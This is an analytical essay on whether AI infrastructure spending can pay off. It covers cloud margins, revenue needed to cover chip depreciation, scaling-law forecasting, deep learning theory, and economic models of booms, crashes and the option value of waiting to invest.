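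The 60% margin is plausible for a large cloud business. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.12 billion in the September quarter, or 36% of its revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). AWS made 39%. Both figures are after depreciation, so the margin before capital costs would be 60% if depreciation took another 21–24% of revenue.

Google Cloud's margin leaves out much of the cost of developing AI. Alphabet reports a separate operating loss of $7.66 billion, which it attributes mainly to AI research and development, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Charging all of that to the cloud business would cut its margin from 36% to 11%. That overstates the cloud business's share, since the research also serves Google's search engine, but it suggests that assuming a 60% margin is optimistic for a company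 that trains frontier models as well as renting out computers. At a 40% margin, the revenue needed in the example is $477 billion.

The Business Times cites estimates that AI would have to earn about $2.5 trillion a year to cover current and planned spending, more than the technology sector's entire revenue today. In the example with five-year chips, that revenue would support nearly $8 trillion of capacity, well above the $5.5 trillion that JPMorgan expects companies to spend by 2030. With three-year chips, it would support $5.8 trillion. The $2.5 trillion estimate is therefore too high unless chips age quickly.

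### The condition for continued scaling

To keep scaling, companies have to repeat the investment, and the capital charges add up. If they spent $1 trillion every year on the terms of the example, the capital charge would reach $953 billion in the fifth year, and they would need about $1.6 trillion of revenue to cover it. They would retire the first chips only after that year. Revenue would have to rise for years even if spending stayed level. If spending grew by a steady percentage, the capital charge would eventually grow at the same rate.

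Companies can therefore keep scaling profitably only if revenue grows about as fast as the capital charge, or faster if revenue starts below it. Otherwise outsiders must fund the gap, which they will do only while they expect revenue to catch up.

Even a sound investment needs outside money at first. In the first year of the example, companies spend $1 trillion and have $191 billion left from revenue after running costs. The other $809 billion must come from their older businesses, lenders or shareholders. Negative free cash flow is therefore normal in the early years of an expansion, whether or not the expansion turns out to be profitable.

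Amazon's accounts allow a rough test of whether revenue is growing fast enough to support its spending. Its net purchases of property and equipment were about $116 billion in the year to September 2025 and $211 billion in the following year. If chips last five years, each dollar spent requires about 32 cents of yearly revenue, so the first year's purchases required $37 billion a year. AWS's annualized revenue rose by about $52 billion over the next twelve months. The second year's purchases require $67 billion a year, and AWS would add $74 billion in a year if it grew by 40%, as Jassy projects for both 2027 and 2028.

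On these assumptions, Amazon passes. If the chips last three years, the two requirements rise to $50 billion and $91 billion, and the projected growth falls short of the $91 billion. The test is too strict in one respect, because it counts Amazon's spending on robots, satellites and replacements for old equipment. It is also too lenient, because OpenAI, which loses billions of dollars a year, has to pay AWS partly with investors' money.

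Alphabet is using investors' money to cover the gap between its spending and its cash flow. In the September quarter, its capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes that quarter, raising more than four times the shortfall. It will need the money soon, because its 2026 plan requires another $63–73 billion of spending in the fourth quarter. JPMorgan expects companies to raise $450 billion for AI from the investment-grade bond market in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026.

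Key4biz reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had about $770 billion of Moody's-adjusted debt in mid-2026, and $2.8 trillion of commitments that Moody's mostly excludes from that figure. About $1 trillion of the commitments are data-centre leases that have not yet begun. Companies cannot easily cancel such contracts, which makes a sudden halt less likely but leaves them with fixed payments if revenue disappoints.

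### How strong is demand?

Jassy told investors that customers were taking up Amazon's new capacity almost as fast as the company installed it. AWS was growing at its fastest rate in nearly five years, and large US companies were spending almost seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Google Cloud had a backlog of $561 billion in signed contracts it had yet to fulfill. Sellers have an interest in reporting such figures, but Moody's, which sells no computing power, also expects no fall in demand in 2027. Buyers have already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028.

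These are mostly orders for computing power, though, and AI companies pay for many of them with money from one another. According to The Business Times, the chipmaker Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which will fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips. Oracle has a contract worth about $300 billion to supply OpenAI with computing power. Such orders show that developers expect to sell a great deal of AI, but it is still unknown whether banks, shops and hospitals will buy enough of it.

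Some AI revenue also replaces revenue a company already had. Alphabet's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, attributed an unexpectedly sharp slowdown in search advertising growth to greater use of AI Mode, a chatbot version of its search engine where the company is still testing advertisements. Growth in search revenue fell from 19% in the March quarter to 12% in the September quarter. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was increasing the number of searches, including commercial ones. The extra searches may earn more once AI Mode carries more advertising, but for now some of Google Cloud's growth only offsets weaker growth elsewhere in Alphabet.

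Customers' own gains are harder to find. According to ABC Color's *Moody's anticipa presiones crediticias y una prueba de rentabilidad para la IA* (2026), Moody's calculates that AI would have to add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for the investment to break even, and says that gains on this scale are not yet visible. The Business Times cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 95% of organisations saw no measurable return after six months. That study dates from July 2025, before the release of the models that companies were using in late 2026, so it is a poor guide to their value. Even if AI raises productivity a lot, the companies building it could still suffer a collapse in profitability.

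There is good evidence that companies will be able to sell their new capacity in 2027. The evidence is much weaker for the 2030s, when data centres built now will still need to earn money.

### How a plateau would change the sums

The *International AI Safety Report* describes a plateau before 2030 as plausible, but a plateau would not necessarily make AI less profitable. A hypothetical developer might spend $10 billion to train a model that then brings in $1.5 billion a month and costs $0.5 billion a month to run.

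| What happens | Earned after running costs | Result after the training cost |
|---|---|---|
| A better model replaces it after 8 months | $8 billion | $2 billion loss |
| Progress stops, and it sells for 24 months at the same price | $24 billion | $14 billion profit |
| Progress stops, rivals catch up, and it sells for 24 months at half the price | $6 billion | $4 billion loss |

A plateau helps the developer if its model earns for longer and it no longer has to pay for a successor, but hurts if customers have no reason to pay extra for its model. If the price halved and the running cost per use stayed the same, the developer would need four times as much use to earn what it did before. Cheaper computing would help, but rivals would benefit too.

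Price competition seems the greater danger, because distillation lets rivals catch up cheaply. A developer whose product is part of its customers' daily work might hold its price for some time. But if it had already committed to buying computing power, needing less for training would not quickly save it money. Anthropic, for example, would have to resell much of the capacity it has committed to or find another use for it.

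Cloud companies would need everyday use of AI to grow enough to fill the capacity they had built for training. If older chips remained good enough to run the models customers wanted, they would bring in revenue for longer, and the revenue needed to break even would fall. But cloud companies would order fewer replacements, so chipmakers would lose sales. Capital spending could fall for a year or more, and larger training runs could go unfunded, even while developers made good profits from their existing models.

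## Does investment need a theory of how learning works?

A company that builds data centres for the 2030s is betting on how good AI models will be by then and on what customers will trust them to do. No theory of learning can settle either point. Investors have paid for scaling anyway, much as mine owners paid for steam engines long before anyone understood heat. But without a theory, investors may get little warning if progress is about to stop.

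### The generalisation puzzle

A model that gives the right answer for every training example may have found a rule that also holds for new examples, or it may have memorised the answers. Classical statistical learning theory studies the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain the theory's central result, which is that with enough examples the gap will probably be small if the model could only have learned rules from a set of limited capacity, one too inflexible to fit every possible dataset. For example, a straight line cannot pass through 20 points scattered at random, so a line that passes close to 20 points is evidence of a real trend, but a curve flexible enough to pass through any 20 points is not, because it would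 fit them even if there were no trend.

Neural networks are flexible in just this way, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained standard networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, then replaced every training label with a random one, so that a cat might be labelled a ship, and trained the same networks again. The networks could match the random labels only by memorizing them. A network with about 1.65 million parameters still matched every training label, and training took only somewhat longer. It classified 9.8% of new pictures correctly, no better than guessing. With the true labels, it also matched every training label, but it classified 89% of new pictures correctly. In a larger test, a network matched 95% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

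The experiment changed only the labels, so the network's capacity stayed the same. A guarantee based on capacity alone has to allow for the gap of 90 percentage points with random labels, so it cannot explain why the gap was only 11 points with true labels. Common precautions against memorising, such as penalising large parameters and training on randomly cropped copies of the pictures, don't explain the difference either. Without them, the network's score on new pictures fell only from 89% to 86%.

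Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that decades-old mathematics already covers such cases. Instead of counting every rule a network could have learned, a guarantee can depend on the rule it did learn, and be stronger for simpler rules. One measure of simplicity is how far a computer can compress the file that holds the trained network. Leaving out some small terms, the guarantee is:

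error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √(C × ln 2 / 2n)

Here C is the compressed size in bits and n is the number of training examples. Suppose a network learns from a million examples and compresses to 20,000 bits. Its error on new cases will almost certainly be at most 8.3 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised a million random labels from ten classes cannot compress below about 3.3 million bits, because the labels themselves contain that much information. The formula's upper limit on its error is then above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Wilson's approach therefore distinguishes the two halves of the experiment, which capacity does not. He reports that researchers have obtained useful guarantees of this kind for language models with billions of parameters.

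Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that such appeals to simplicity explain much. In their view, classical theory includes a proven link between simple sets of rules and good generalisation, while the newer accounts use "simplicity" for properties of individual networks that have no proven link to generalisation. Wilson's formula is a theorem, but it holds for any ranking of rules fixed in advance, so it does not favour simple ones. It also does not explain why training on real data produces networks that compress well, and Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood. Both sides would accept that the guarantee can be calculated only after a network has been trained, and this limitation matters more to an investor than their dispute.

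### The state of the theory

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic but describe present understanding as primitive. Engineers still discover training methods largely by trial and error and rarely use theory in their daily work. Nobody knows why prediction error follows a power law or what determines its exponent, and no framework can reliably predict the exponent from the data and the network's design.

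They see a theory emerging from five lines of research. Some theorists solve simplified networks exactly and find that these learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Others study networks of infinite width, much as physicists derive the behaviour of a gas by imagining infinitely many particles. Experimenters look for regularities such as scaling laws and leave the explanation for later. A fourth group works out how training settings should change with the size of a model. A fifth compares networks and finds that large ones often come to represent the world in similar ways even when their designs or training data differ, which suggests that one theory might cover many of them.

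The research on training settings has already saved developers money. An important setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. With the standard method, the best learning rate shifts as networks get wider, so a value tuned on a small model is wrong for a large one. Maximal update parameterisation rescales the settings so that the best value stays nearly constant, which lets developers tune a small model cheaply and reuse the result. The mathematics behind it describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works at realistic sizes. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) complains in *Position* that theorems about idealised networks rarely lead to predictions testable on real models.

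*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a forecast from first principles. It calculates the exponent from two properties of a body of text. One is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and the other is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the exponents measured by training small models on two collections of text. It applies only when data is the limiting factor, and both collections are tiny compared with a frontier developer's. If the formula held at full scale, developers could estimate how steeply error would fall as they added data, but not which jobs the resulting model could do.

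Simon and colleagues expect researchers to solve ten open problems within the next decade, including how to predict exponents. They are promoting the field and recruiting for it, so their timetable may be optimistic. Even if they are right, the theory will probably be ready only after companies have spent the $5.5 trillion that JPMorgan expects by 2030.

### Forecasting where improvement will stop

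Investors could use a theory of how learning works to forecast where improvement will stop and to be confident of how a model will behave in untested situations. Forecasters currently extrapolate from past results, which works well for prediction error but much less well for performance on particular tasks.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks to see how scores changed as the models' prediction error fell. On 18 tasks (39%), the scores lay close to a simple curve that becomes a straight line once the error is suitably transformed. On the other 28, scores got worse as the error fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

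Small changes in method could also alter the result. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second project, and three of them scaled differently there. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. The text used to measure prediction error mattered too. On a test of answering questions in conversation, the researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text. Which collection looked better depended on whether they measured the models' error on web text or on computer code.

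The 39% figure describes one project's tasks and models and is not a general rate for frontier models. Some trends may also have been hidden. On one set of yes-or-no questions, for example, a trend was visible only when the models covered a wide enough range of prediction error. Irregular results on single tasks may also partly cancel out for an investor whose revenue depends on thousands of different uses, but a company whose product depends on one ability, such as reading medical scans, cannot count on that.

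Other researchers have found more regular results by holding the training data fixed. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relation between training error and error on other tasks depends most on the choice of pretraining data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, build on evidence that models with the same training data and the same prediction error have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. When they compared two designs, accuracy on several simple tasks followed a single trend for both. A researcher can therefore choose between designs by comparing prediction error alone.

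This correspondence is less useful to an investor. It implies that two models with equal error will be equally capable, but investors can't use it to predict what a model will be able to do at a lower error than any model has reached. It also no longer holds when the data change, and developers often improve their data from one model to the next.

Statistical forecasts can be fairly accurate without explaining how learning works. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's future scores from its past scores and its errors on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a standard curve. In their benchmark study, Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that a larger pretrained model often scored below a smaller one, but the scores of the best refined models rose much more consistently with compute.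 They also warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise what a given amount of compute achieves. A forecast built from past models would miss such a change until the new models arrived.

None of these methods shows where the gains from scaling will end. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and successfully predicted the error of one with 268 million. They needed to try as many as 256 combinations of training settings at each size, because with only 4 or 16 the law did not appear reliably. When they extended the curves further, separate samples of training runs gave very different estimates of the error that no amount of scaling removes. They conclude that such estimates are unreliable until the curve has begun to level off.

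Two invented curves illustrate the problem. One falls towards zero and the other towards a floor of 0.5.

| Compute | Error with no floor | Error with a floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10× | 0.891 | 0.884 |
| 100× | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| 10,000× | 0.631 | 0.673 |
| 1,000,000× | 0.501 | 0.602 |

Over the first hundredfold increase, the curves differ by at most about 1%, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide. After a millionfold increase, further scaling could remove all of the remaining 0.50 on the first curve, but only another 0.10 on the second.

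In the same study, this uncertainty affected the choice between two places to put a component called a normalisation layer. One design did better at every size the researchers tested. Their prediction of whether the other would overtake it at larger sizes depended on whether they let each design have its own floor or assumed a common one.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, which shows that a well-equipped developer can extrapolate much further than these small experiments did. But predicting the next model's error is easier than finding the error floor, and investors who fund data centres for several generations of models would need to know both.

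### Technologies that preceded their theory

Steam engines found buyers long before anyone had a general theory of how heat engines work. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of the limits of heat engines in 1824, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Mine owners did not need the theory, because they could measure how much water an engine pumped and how much coal it burned. James Watt and his business partner based their fee on such measurements, charging customers a third of the value of the coal that Watt's engine saved compared with Newcomen's. Simon and colleagues cite steam engines as a precedent for deep learning, along with aeroplanes, which inventors also developed partly by trial and error.

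Aspirin is a similar case from medicine. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and doctors and patients relied on it because it worked. In 1971, the pharmacologist John Vane showed how, finding that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation.

AI's history fits the pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues published their random-label experiment in 2016, and researchers still disagree about how to explain its results. Over the same decade, companies increased their spending on AI to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The theory has been missing throughout the boom, so its absence alone cannot explain why the boom would end at a particular time.

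The precedents have weaknesses, however. People remember the technologies that succeeded without a theory better than those that failed for lack of one. Trial and error was also less risky in those cases because each trial cost less. A mine owner could buy one engine and measure its coal use before ordering a second, whereas an AI developer may have to commit billions of dollars before it can test the model.

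The history of steam also shows that investors in AI lack a theory of how much improvement is possible. Under the laws of thermodynamics, an engine that takes in heat at 100°C and gives it off at 30°C can turn at most 19% of that heat into work, however well it is built. An engineer who knows this will try to get past 19% by raising the temperature of the steam, not by looking for a better valve. Newcomen's successors improved their engines for a century without knowing how much improvement was left, and AI developers are in the same position.

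### Customers who need more than test results

Airlines and hospitals can use only what their regulators allow. To win these customers, a developer may have to show how its model will behave in conditions that tests did not cover.

The classical theory would not provide this assurance even if someone extended it to explain modern networks. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. A guarantee for a network trained on pictures of roads in daylight would not apply to pictures taken at night. Providing assurance about unfamiliar situations is therefore harder than explaining the random-label experiment.

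Testing alone can't always make up for a missing theory. Aviation regulators expect any failure that could destroy a large airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate by testing, with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night 342 years. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers designed the system and whether its software meets each written requirement. Such checks are difficult with a neural network because nobody can match its billions of parameters to a list of requirements.

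Medical regulators are a weaker example, at least for drugs. Since 1962, US law has required companies to show through controlled studies that a new drug works, but not to know how. Trials are enough because a drug stays the same after approval and doctors mostly prescribe it for known conditions. A narrow AI system that reads one kind of scan could pass a similar trial. A general model that people use for many purposes and its developer replaces within months would be much harder to approve this way.

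The theory that Simon and colleagues expect to emerge would help only indirectly. It would mainly describe averages over a whole model, such as its prediction error, and they place it further from a model's observable behaviour than other kinds of AI research. But they hope it will give safety work a rigorous foundation, and they argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe.

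If developers cannot satisfy such regulators, AI revenue will have less room to grow, which could matter a great deal to companies whose spending assumes that AI will spread into every industry. Developers would keep the revenue they already earn from customers who can check a model's work themselves, for example by running the code it writes.

### Whether missing theory could cause a halt

The lack of a theory is unlikely to halt investment on its own, but it could lead investors to misjudge a disappointing training run or a shortfall in revenue. They might sell during a delay that developers were about to overcome, or keep investing after the gains from scaling had levelled off.

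A theory of how learning works could encourage or discourage investment. If researchers proved that scaling could improve today's models only slightly, investors would have a good reason to stop funding larger ones immediately. If they proved that scaling could go much further, investors would find it easier to wait out a bad year. Nobody has such a proof yet, so investors have to account for a wide range of outcomes. The lack of a theory therefore makes a halt harder to foresee, but does not clearly make it more likely.

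## How do rational investors act when the limit is unknown?

Investors who know that AI has a limit, but not where it is, can reasonably keep paying for more capacity until they reach it. Economists have built several models of this situation, and in some of them a boom ends in a crash even though nobody acted foolishly. Whether investors build too much or too little before reaching the limit depends on the model. Most of the models also use a fixed limit, but new methods can raise the limit for AI.

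### How learning about a ceiling leads to a crash

Zeira (1997), in *Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes*, starts with a single share whose dividends grow until a date nobody knows and then stay level forever. Investors begin with a range of dates they consider possible. Each further year of growth rules out the earliest remaining dates, so investors raise their estimates of how long growth will last and how high dividends will end up, and the share price rises. When dividends stop growing, the price falls because it had reflected the possibility of further growth.

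Suppose, for example, that demand for AI computing has a ceiling of between 1 and 10 units, with each whole number equally likely, and companies build one unit a year. Once they have found customers for the first unit, the average of the possible ceilings is 5.5. Once they have found customers for the fifth, they know that the ceiling is at least 5, and the average has risen to 7.5. If the sixth unit finds no customers, their estimate of the ceiling drops from 7.5 to 5, although they are selling as much as the year before. Zeira stresses that a crash can occur when dividends merely stop rising. AI shares could therefore collapse without any fall in AI revenue.

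Shareholders know this could happen and want compensation for the risk. If a share costs $150, would fall to $100 at the ceiling, and has a 10% chance of getting there this year, the expected loss from a crash is $5 a year. For anyone to hold the share, it must gain about $5 more than it otherwise would in each year without a crash. Its price can therefore rise steeply even when investors take the risk of a crash seriously.

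Zeira then adds production. Companies add capital as fast as they can, because each unit earns more than it costs until the economy reaches full capacity. Capital beyond that produces nothing, so at that point investment stops completely and prices crash. Prices still end up higher than before the boom, because the economy has grown. Chile's stock market followed this pattern. Adjusted for inflation, share prices rose from 100 at the end of 1975 to 1,020 in June 1980, then fell to 400 by early 1983. Such cases are weak evidence for the theory, because irrational enthusiasm about a real improvement could produce the same path.

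The theory fits AI because companies can expand only so fast and nobody knows how far. But Zeira assumes capital never wears out. Companies at AI's ceiling would still have to replace old chips, so their spending would not fall to zero. He also assumes companies pay for expansion out of their profits, as the hyperscalers mostly did until recently.

In another version of the model, the unknown is how many people are willing to buy shares. Prices rise while a new group of investors enters the market and crash when no more are left to enter. AI companies are now turning to lenders and shareholders who had not funded them before, and how many of these exist is as uncertain as the technical limit. Running out of them would cause a crash even if AI had met no technical obstacle.

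### Why confidence can grow with the market

In the invented case above, the chance that a new unit will stand empty rises as companies build, from 1 in 10 for the second unit to 1 in 2 for the tenth. Barbarino and Jovanovic (2004), in *Shakeouts and Market Crashes*, study the opposite case, in which a market looks safer as it grows.

In their model, an industry sells to an unknown number of customers who all pay the same price. Companies cannot reverse their investment, and if capacity ever exceeds demand, all of it becomes worthless. Until then, the value of a unit of capacity is:

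value today = this year's income + β × (chance of not meeting the ceiling) × next year's value

Here β is a discount factor, slightly below 1, that makes later income count for less. Companies keep building until another unit costs as much as its expected future value, the second part of the sum. A unit of existing capacity is therefore worth this year's income plus the cost of a new unit. Since income per unit is constant, share prices can rise only if building gets more expensive.

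Share prices rise before the crash if two conditions hold. The first is a convex cost of investment, meaning that the more the industry builds in a year, the more it pays for each unit. AI meets this condition because companies are competing for scarce power and memory. The second is a declining hazard, where the hazard is the chance that the ceiling lies just beyond current capacity, given that companies have not reached it yet. If either the hazard or the cost per unit stays constant, share prices stay flat until the crash.

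A declining hazard makes sense if most new markets are duds and only a few grow very large, as Barbarino and Jovanovic (2007) explain in the published version of the paper, because a market that has already grown large is probably not a dud. Investors become more optimistic with each expansion, so the ratio of share prices to earnings rises while earnings per unit of capacity stay flat. Someone who forecast earnings from past earnings alone would think the investors were irrational.

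Barbarino and Jovanovic fitted the model to the US telecoms industry for 1971–2001, a period that ended with the crash of 2000. They chose its parameters to match averages such as the industry's price-earnings ratio of almost 18. The fitted curves follow the general rise but show too much early growth in two of the three data series and too little growth in the late 1990s, at the height of the boom.

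The declining hazard has little direct support. In an earlier draft, Barbarino and Jovanovic (2003) looked for it in sales data on 16 products and 35 broader industries, treating a lasting break in sales growth as a sign that a market had reached its ceiling. The hazard fell at first and then moved irregularly, and they called the evidence "not conclusive".

Even if the hazard does decline, AI investment may not become much safer. Barbarino and Jovanovic used a Pareto distribution for the telecoms fit. With their fitted value, a market of 100 units has a 5.3% chance of reaching its ceiling while it adds 10 units, and a market of 1,000 units has only a 0.6% chance. But both have a 33% chance of reaching it before they double. Markets in the model become safer because their percentage growth slows each year. AI developers plan in multiples, such as ten times the compute of the last model, and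 each tenfold increase would be as risky as the one before.

The exact percentages are not very reliable. Barbarino and Jovanovic used a 96% chance of surviving each year to get the fitted value, but their formula gives about 99% with the averages they report, and that higher chance would make every expansion less risky.

### Did companies build too slowly?

A surprising result is that telecoms capacity grew too slowly for society's good. A company that builds capacity helps every other company learn whether enough customers exist, but pays for that capacity alone. Companies ignore this benefit to others, so they build less than would be best for everyone. By this reasoning, society would have been better off if companies had built faster and the telecoms crash had come sooner.

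This conclusion is about what was best given the information available at the time. It assumes that a crash wastes only the money spent on useless capacity, with no bank failing because a borrower could not repay, and that companies are too small for any of them to gain by being first. But a frontier developer may win customers by training a larger model before its rivals do, which gives it a private reason to build quickly. If a crash could also cause bank failures, AI companies could easily be building too fast.

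Other parts of the model apply better to AI. When the industry stops building, its suppliers' profits disappear, and a supplier that sells to no other industry loses all its value. Chipmakers would therefore be badly exposed to a halt in AI construction. The 2003 draft also notes that capacity can far exceed demand only if it takes a long time to build. The draft cites an estimate of 24 months for large telecoms projects and the example of the Empire State Building, which was commissioned before the 1929 crash and stayed largely vacant until the Second World War. AI companies likewise have many data centres under construction at once, and they would still be finishing some of them after demand had stopped growing.

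### A bet that doubles each time

The risk of repeated expansion is easier to see in an illustrative example. Suppose AI companies double their capacity in rounds. A round that costs K returns 1.5K if they do not meet the ceiling and 0.3K if they do. If q is the chance of meeting it, the expected return is:

1.5K × (1 − q) + 0.3K × q = (1.5 − 1.2q) × K

Building is worthwhile if the expected return exceeds K, which is true when the risk q is below about 42%. At a 20% risk, the expected return is 1.26K, so a company that refused to build would be turning down a good investment. Yet companies that accept this risk four times in a row avoid a crash only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

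The table shows results for companies that spend $100 billion on the first round, double their spending each time and stop after the fourth round or at the ceiling.

| Outcome | Probability | Cost of the last round | Cost of all earlier rounds | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling met in round 1 | 20% | $100 billion | – | $70 billion loss |
| Ceiling met in round 2 | 16% | $200 billion | $100 billion | $90 billion loss |
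| Ceiling met in round 3 | 13% | $400 billion | $300 billion | $130 billion loss |
| Ceiling met in round 4 | 10% | $800 billion | $700 billion | $210 billion loss |
| Ceiling not met | 41% | $800 billion | $700 billion | $750 billion profit |

On average, the companies make $241 billion, but they lose money 59% of the time. With repeated doubling, the last tranche is about as large as all the earlier ones together, so the earlier profits cannot cover the loss on the last. If the companies continued until they reached the ceiling, they would certainly lose money overall, even though every round was a good bet when they made it. An individual investor can avoid this by selling after a few good rounds, but someone else must then own the last tranche.

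Actual AI spending has grown a little less steeply. Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 is 72% higher than in 2025. If a company kept up that rate for many years, its latest year of spending would be about 72% as large as all its earlier spending combined, so a great deal of money would still be at risk if scaling then reached its limit.

A run of good results also makes investors more confident, whether or not the risk is low. Suppose they think the risk of a crash in each round is either 10% or 50%, with equal probability, so their first estimate is 30%. After one round without a crash, the estimate falls to 24%, and after three it falls to 16%. If the true risk is 50%, every round is a bad investment, but the companies still have a one-in-eight chance of getting through three. Investors would then estimate the risk at about half their original figure, while the fourth round is eight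 times as large as the first.

The example simplifies in AI's favour by assuming that earlier rounds keep their full profit even if a later one fails. That would be true only if the earlier rounds had already earned back their cost. Data centres built in 2026 need many years of revenue to do that, so reaching a ceiling in 2028 would also reduce the return on what companies have already built.

### Uncertainty raises prices but can delay construction

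Uncertainty about the ceiling can make a young company more valuable, because its shareholders can gain far more than they can lose. A standard formula for the price of a share is:

price = next year's dividend / (r − g)

Here r is the return that investors require and g is the rate at which dividends grow. If r is 15% and g is known to be 5%, the share is worth 10 times its next dividend. If g is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, the share is worth 6.7 times the dividend at 0% and 20 times at 10%, an average of 13.3. Expected growth is still 5%, but uncertainty raises the price by a third.

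*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2004) uses this effect to argue that technology shares may not have been overpriced in March 2000, when the Nasdaq index stood at 5,048. By October 2002 it had fallen to 1,114. In the paper's example, investors require a 20% return and pay 50 times the next dividend. To justify that price, they must expect dividends to grow 18% a year if they are certain of the growth rate, but an average of 13.06% is enough if they are uncertain. The example is somewhat extreme because its range of possible growth rates runs almost up to 20%, where the formula gives an infinite price. A few very high growth rates therefore account for much of the value.

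For the Nasdaq, Pastor and Veronesi used a fuller model that also works for companies that pay no dividends. They calculated how uncertain investors must have been to pay the prices of March 2000 and judged that level of uncertainty plausible, partly because it implied price swings about as large as the real ones. Uncertainty raised prices most when investors required little extra return for holding shares, as in the late 1990s. Pastor and Veronesi argue that the prices do not prove investors were irrational, but they do not claim that investors were fully rational.

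Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies the theory to AI. It concludes that share prices will fall relative to earnings as AI's economic importance becomes clearer, though the models do not predict when the boom will end or whether it will end badly. Good news can thus lower valuations by removing the hope of something even better. Companies could keep building through such a repricing.

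Uncertainty can also be a reason to delay construction. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $1,100 − $800 = $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, which is $86 more. The company should wait, even though the factory looks profitable today, because it cannot get its money back if it builds now and the price falls.

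This "option value" of waiting can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a company should wait to invest until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Pindyck notes that the owner of a steel plant could sell it to another steel company, but would get little for it if demand for steel had fallen. Investment in AI data centres is similarly hard to reverse, because an AI company with too many chips would be selling them just when its rivals also had too many.

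The two effects of uncertainty are compatible, since one concerns a company's value and the other the timing of its spending. Pindyck found both in a separate model of how much capacity a company should build. Moderate uncertainty made the best capacity much smaller than if the company could undo its investment, and much of the company's value came from the possibility of growing later. Investors could therefore value an AI developer highly and still want it to build slowly.

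### When competition removes the reason to wait

Waiting is most valuable to a company that has an opportunity to itself, loses little income by delaying and expects to learn a lot in the meantime. Rivals can make waiting less valuable. In Pindyck's example, suppose that another company might take the whole market during the year of waiting, and that building now would keep it out. If the chance of losing the market is above 22%, waiting is worth less than the $300 from building now, so the company should build immediately. Pindyck himself lists pre-empting competitors among the reasons a company might be unable to wait.

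Frontier developers are in much this position, because they could lose their customers if they paused for a year to study the market. High share prices also discourage waiting, because they let a company fund construction by giving up only a small part of its ownership. Option value should matter more to a neocloud or property company with no customer to lose, or to a hyperscaler deciding how much to build beyond existing orders.

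Waiting also has to bring information, which is one of the conditions for option value that the economist Zhao lists in his lecture slides. The price of widgets will change whatever the company does, but nobody can know how good a much larger AI model is until somebody trains one. If every developer waited, they would learn more about demand for existing models and could run small experiments, but the ceiling would remain unknown. One developer could wait for another to take the risk, as happens in Barbarino and Jovanovic's model, where this behaviour makes construction too slow. That strategy works only if the follower can catch up cheaply. Distillation makes catching up easier, which favours waiting, while customers who stay with the first good product make it harder.

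Competition can lead each company to build now, even though it does not make the investment any safer and even if all of them would do better by agreeing to wait.

### Learning from what others do

Investors can learn about the ceiling from one another as well as from results, and this can produce a boom in a technology whose quality does not justify one. In *Herding through booms and busts*, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) model entrepreneurs deciding whether to adopt a new technology of unknown quality. Each has some private information and can see roughly how many others are adopting. Because they rely on similar news and market reports, their private information can be wrong in the same direction.

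Trouble starts with what Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel call a "false-positive", such as a poor technology that companies advertise with overly promising benchmark tests. Many entrepreneurs adopt it, and others who see this reasonably conclude that the technology is probably good and adopt it too. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all new technologies are good, and that all of the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones meet with early enthusiasm. Then someone who follows the enthusiasm will be right ten times out of eleven, and wrong along with almost everyone else the other time.

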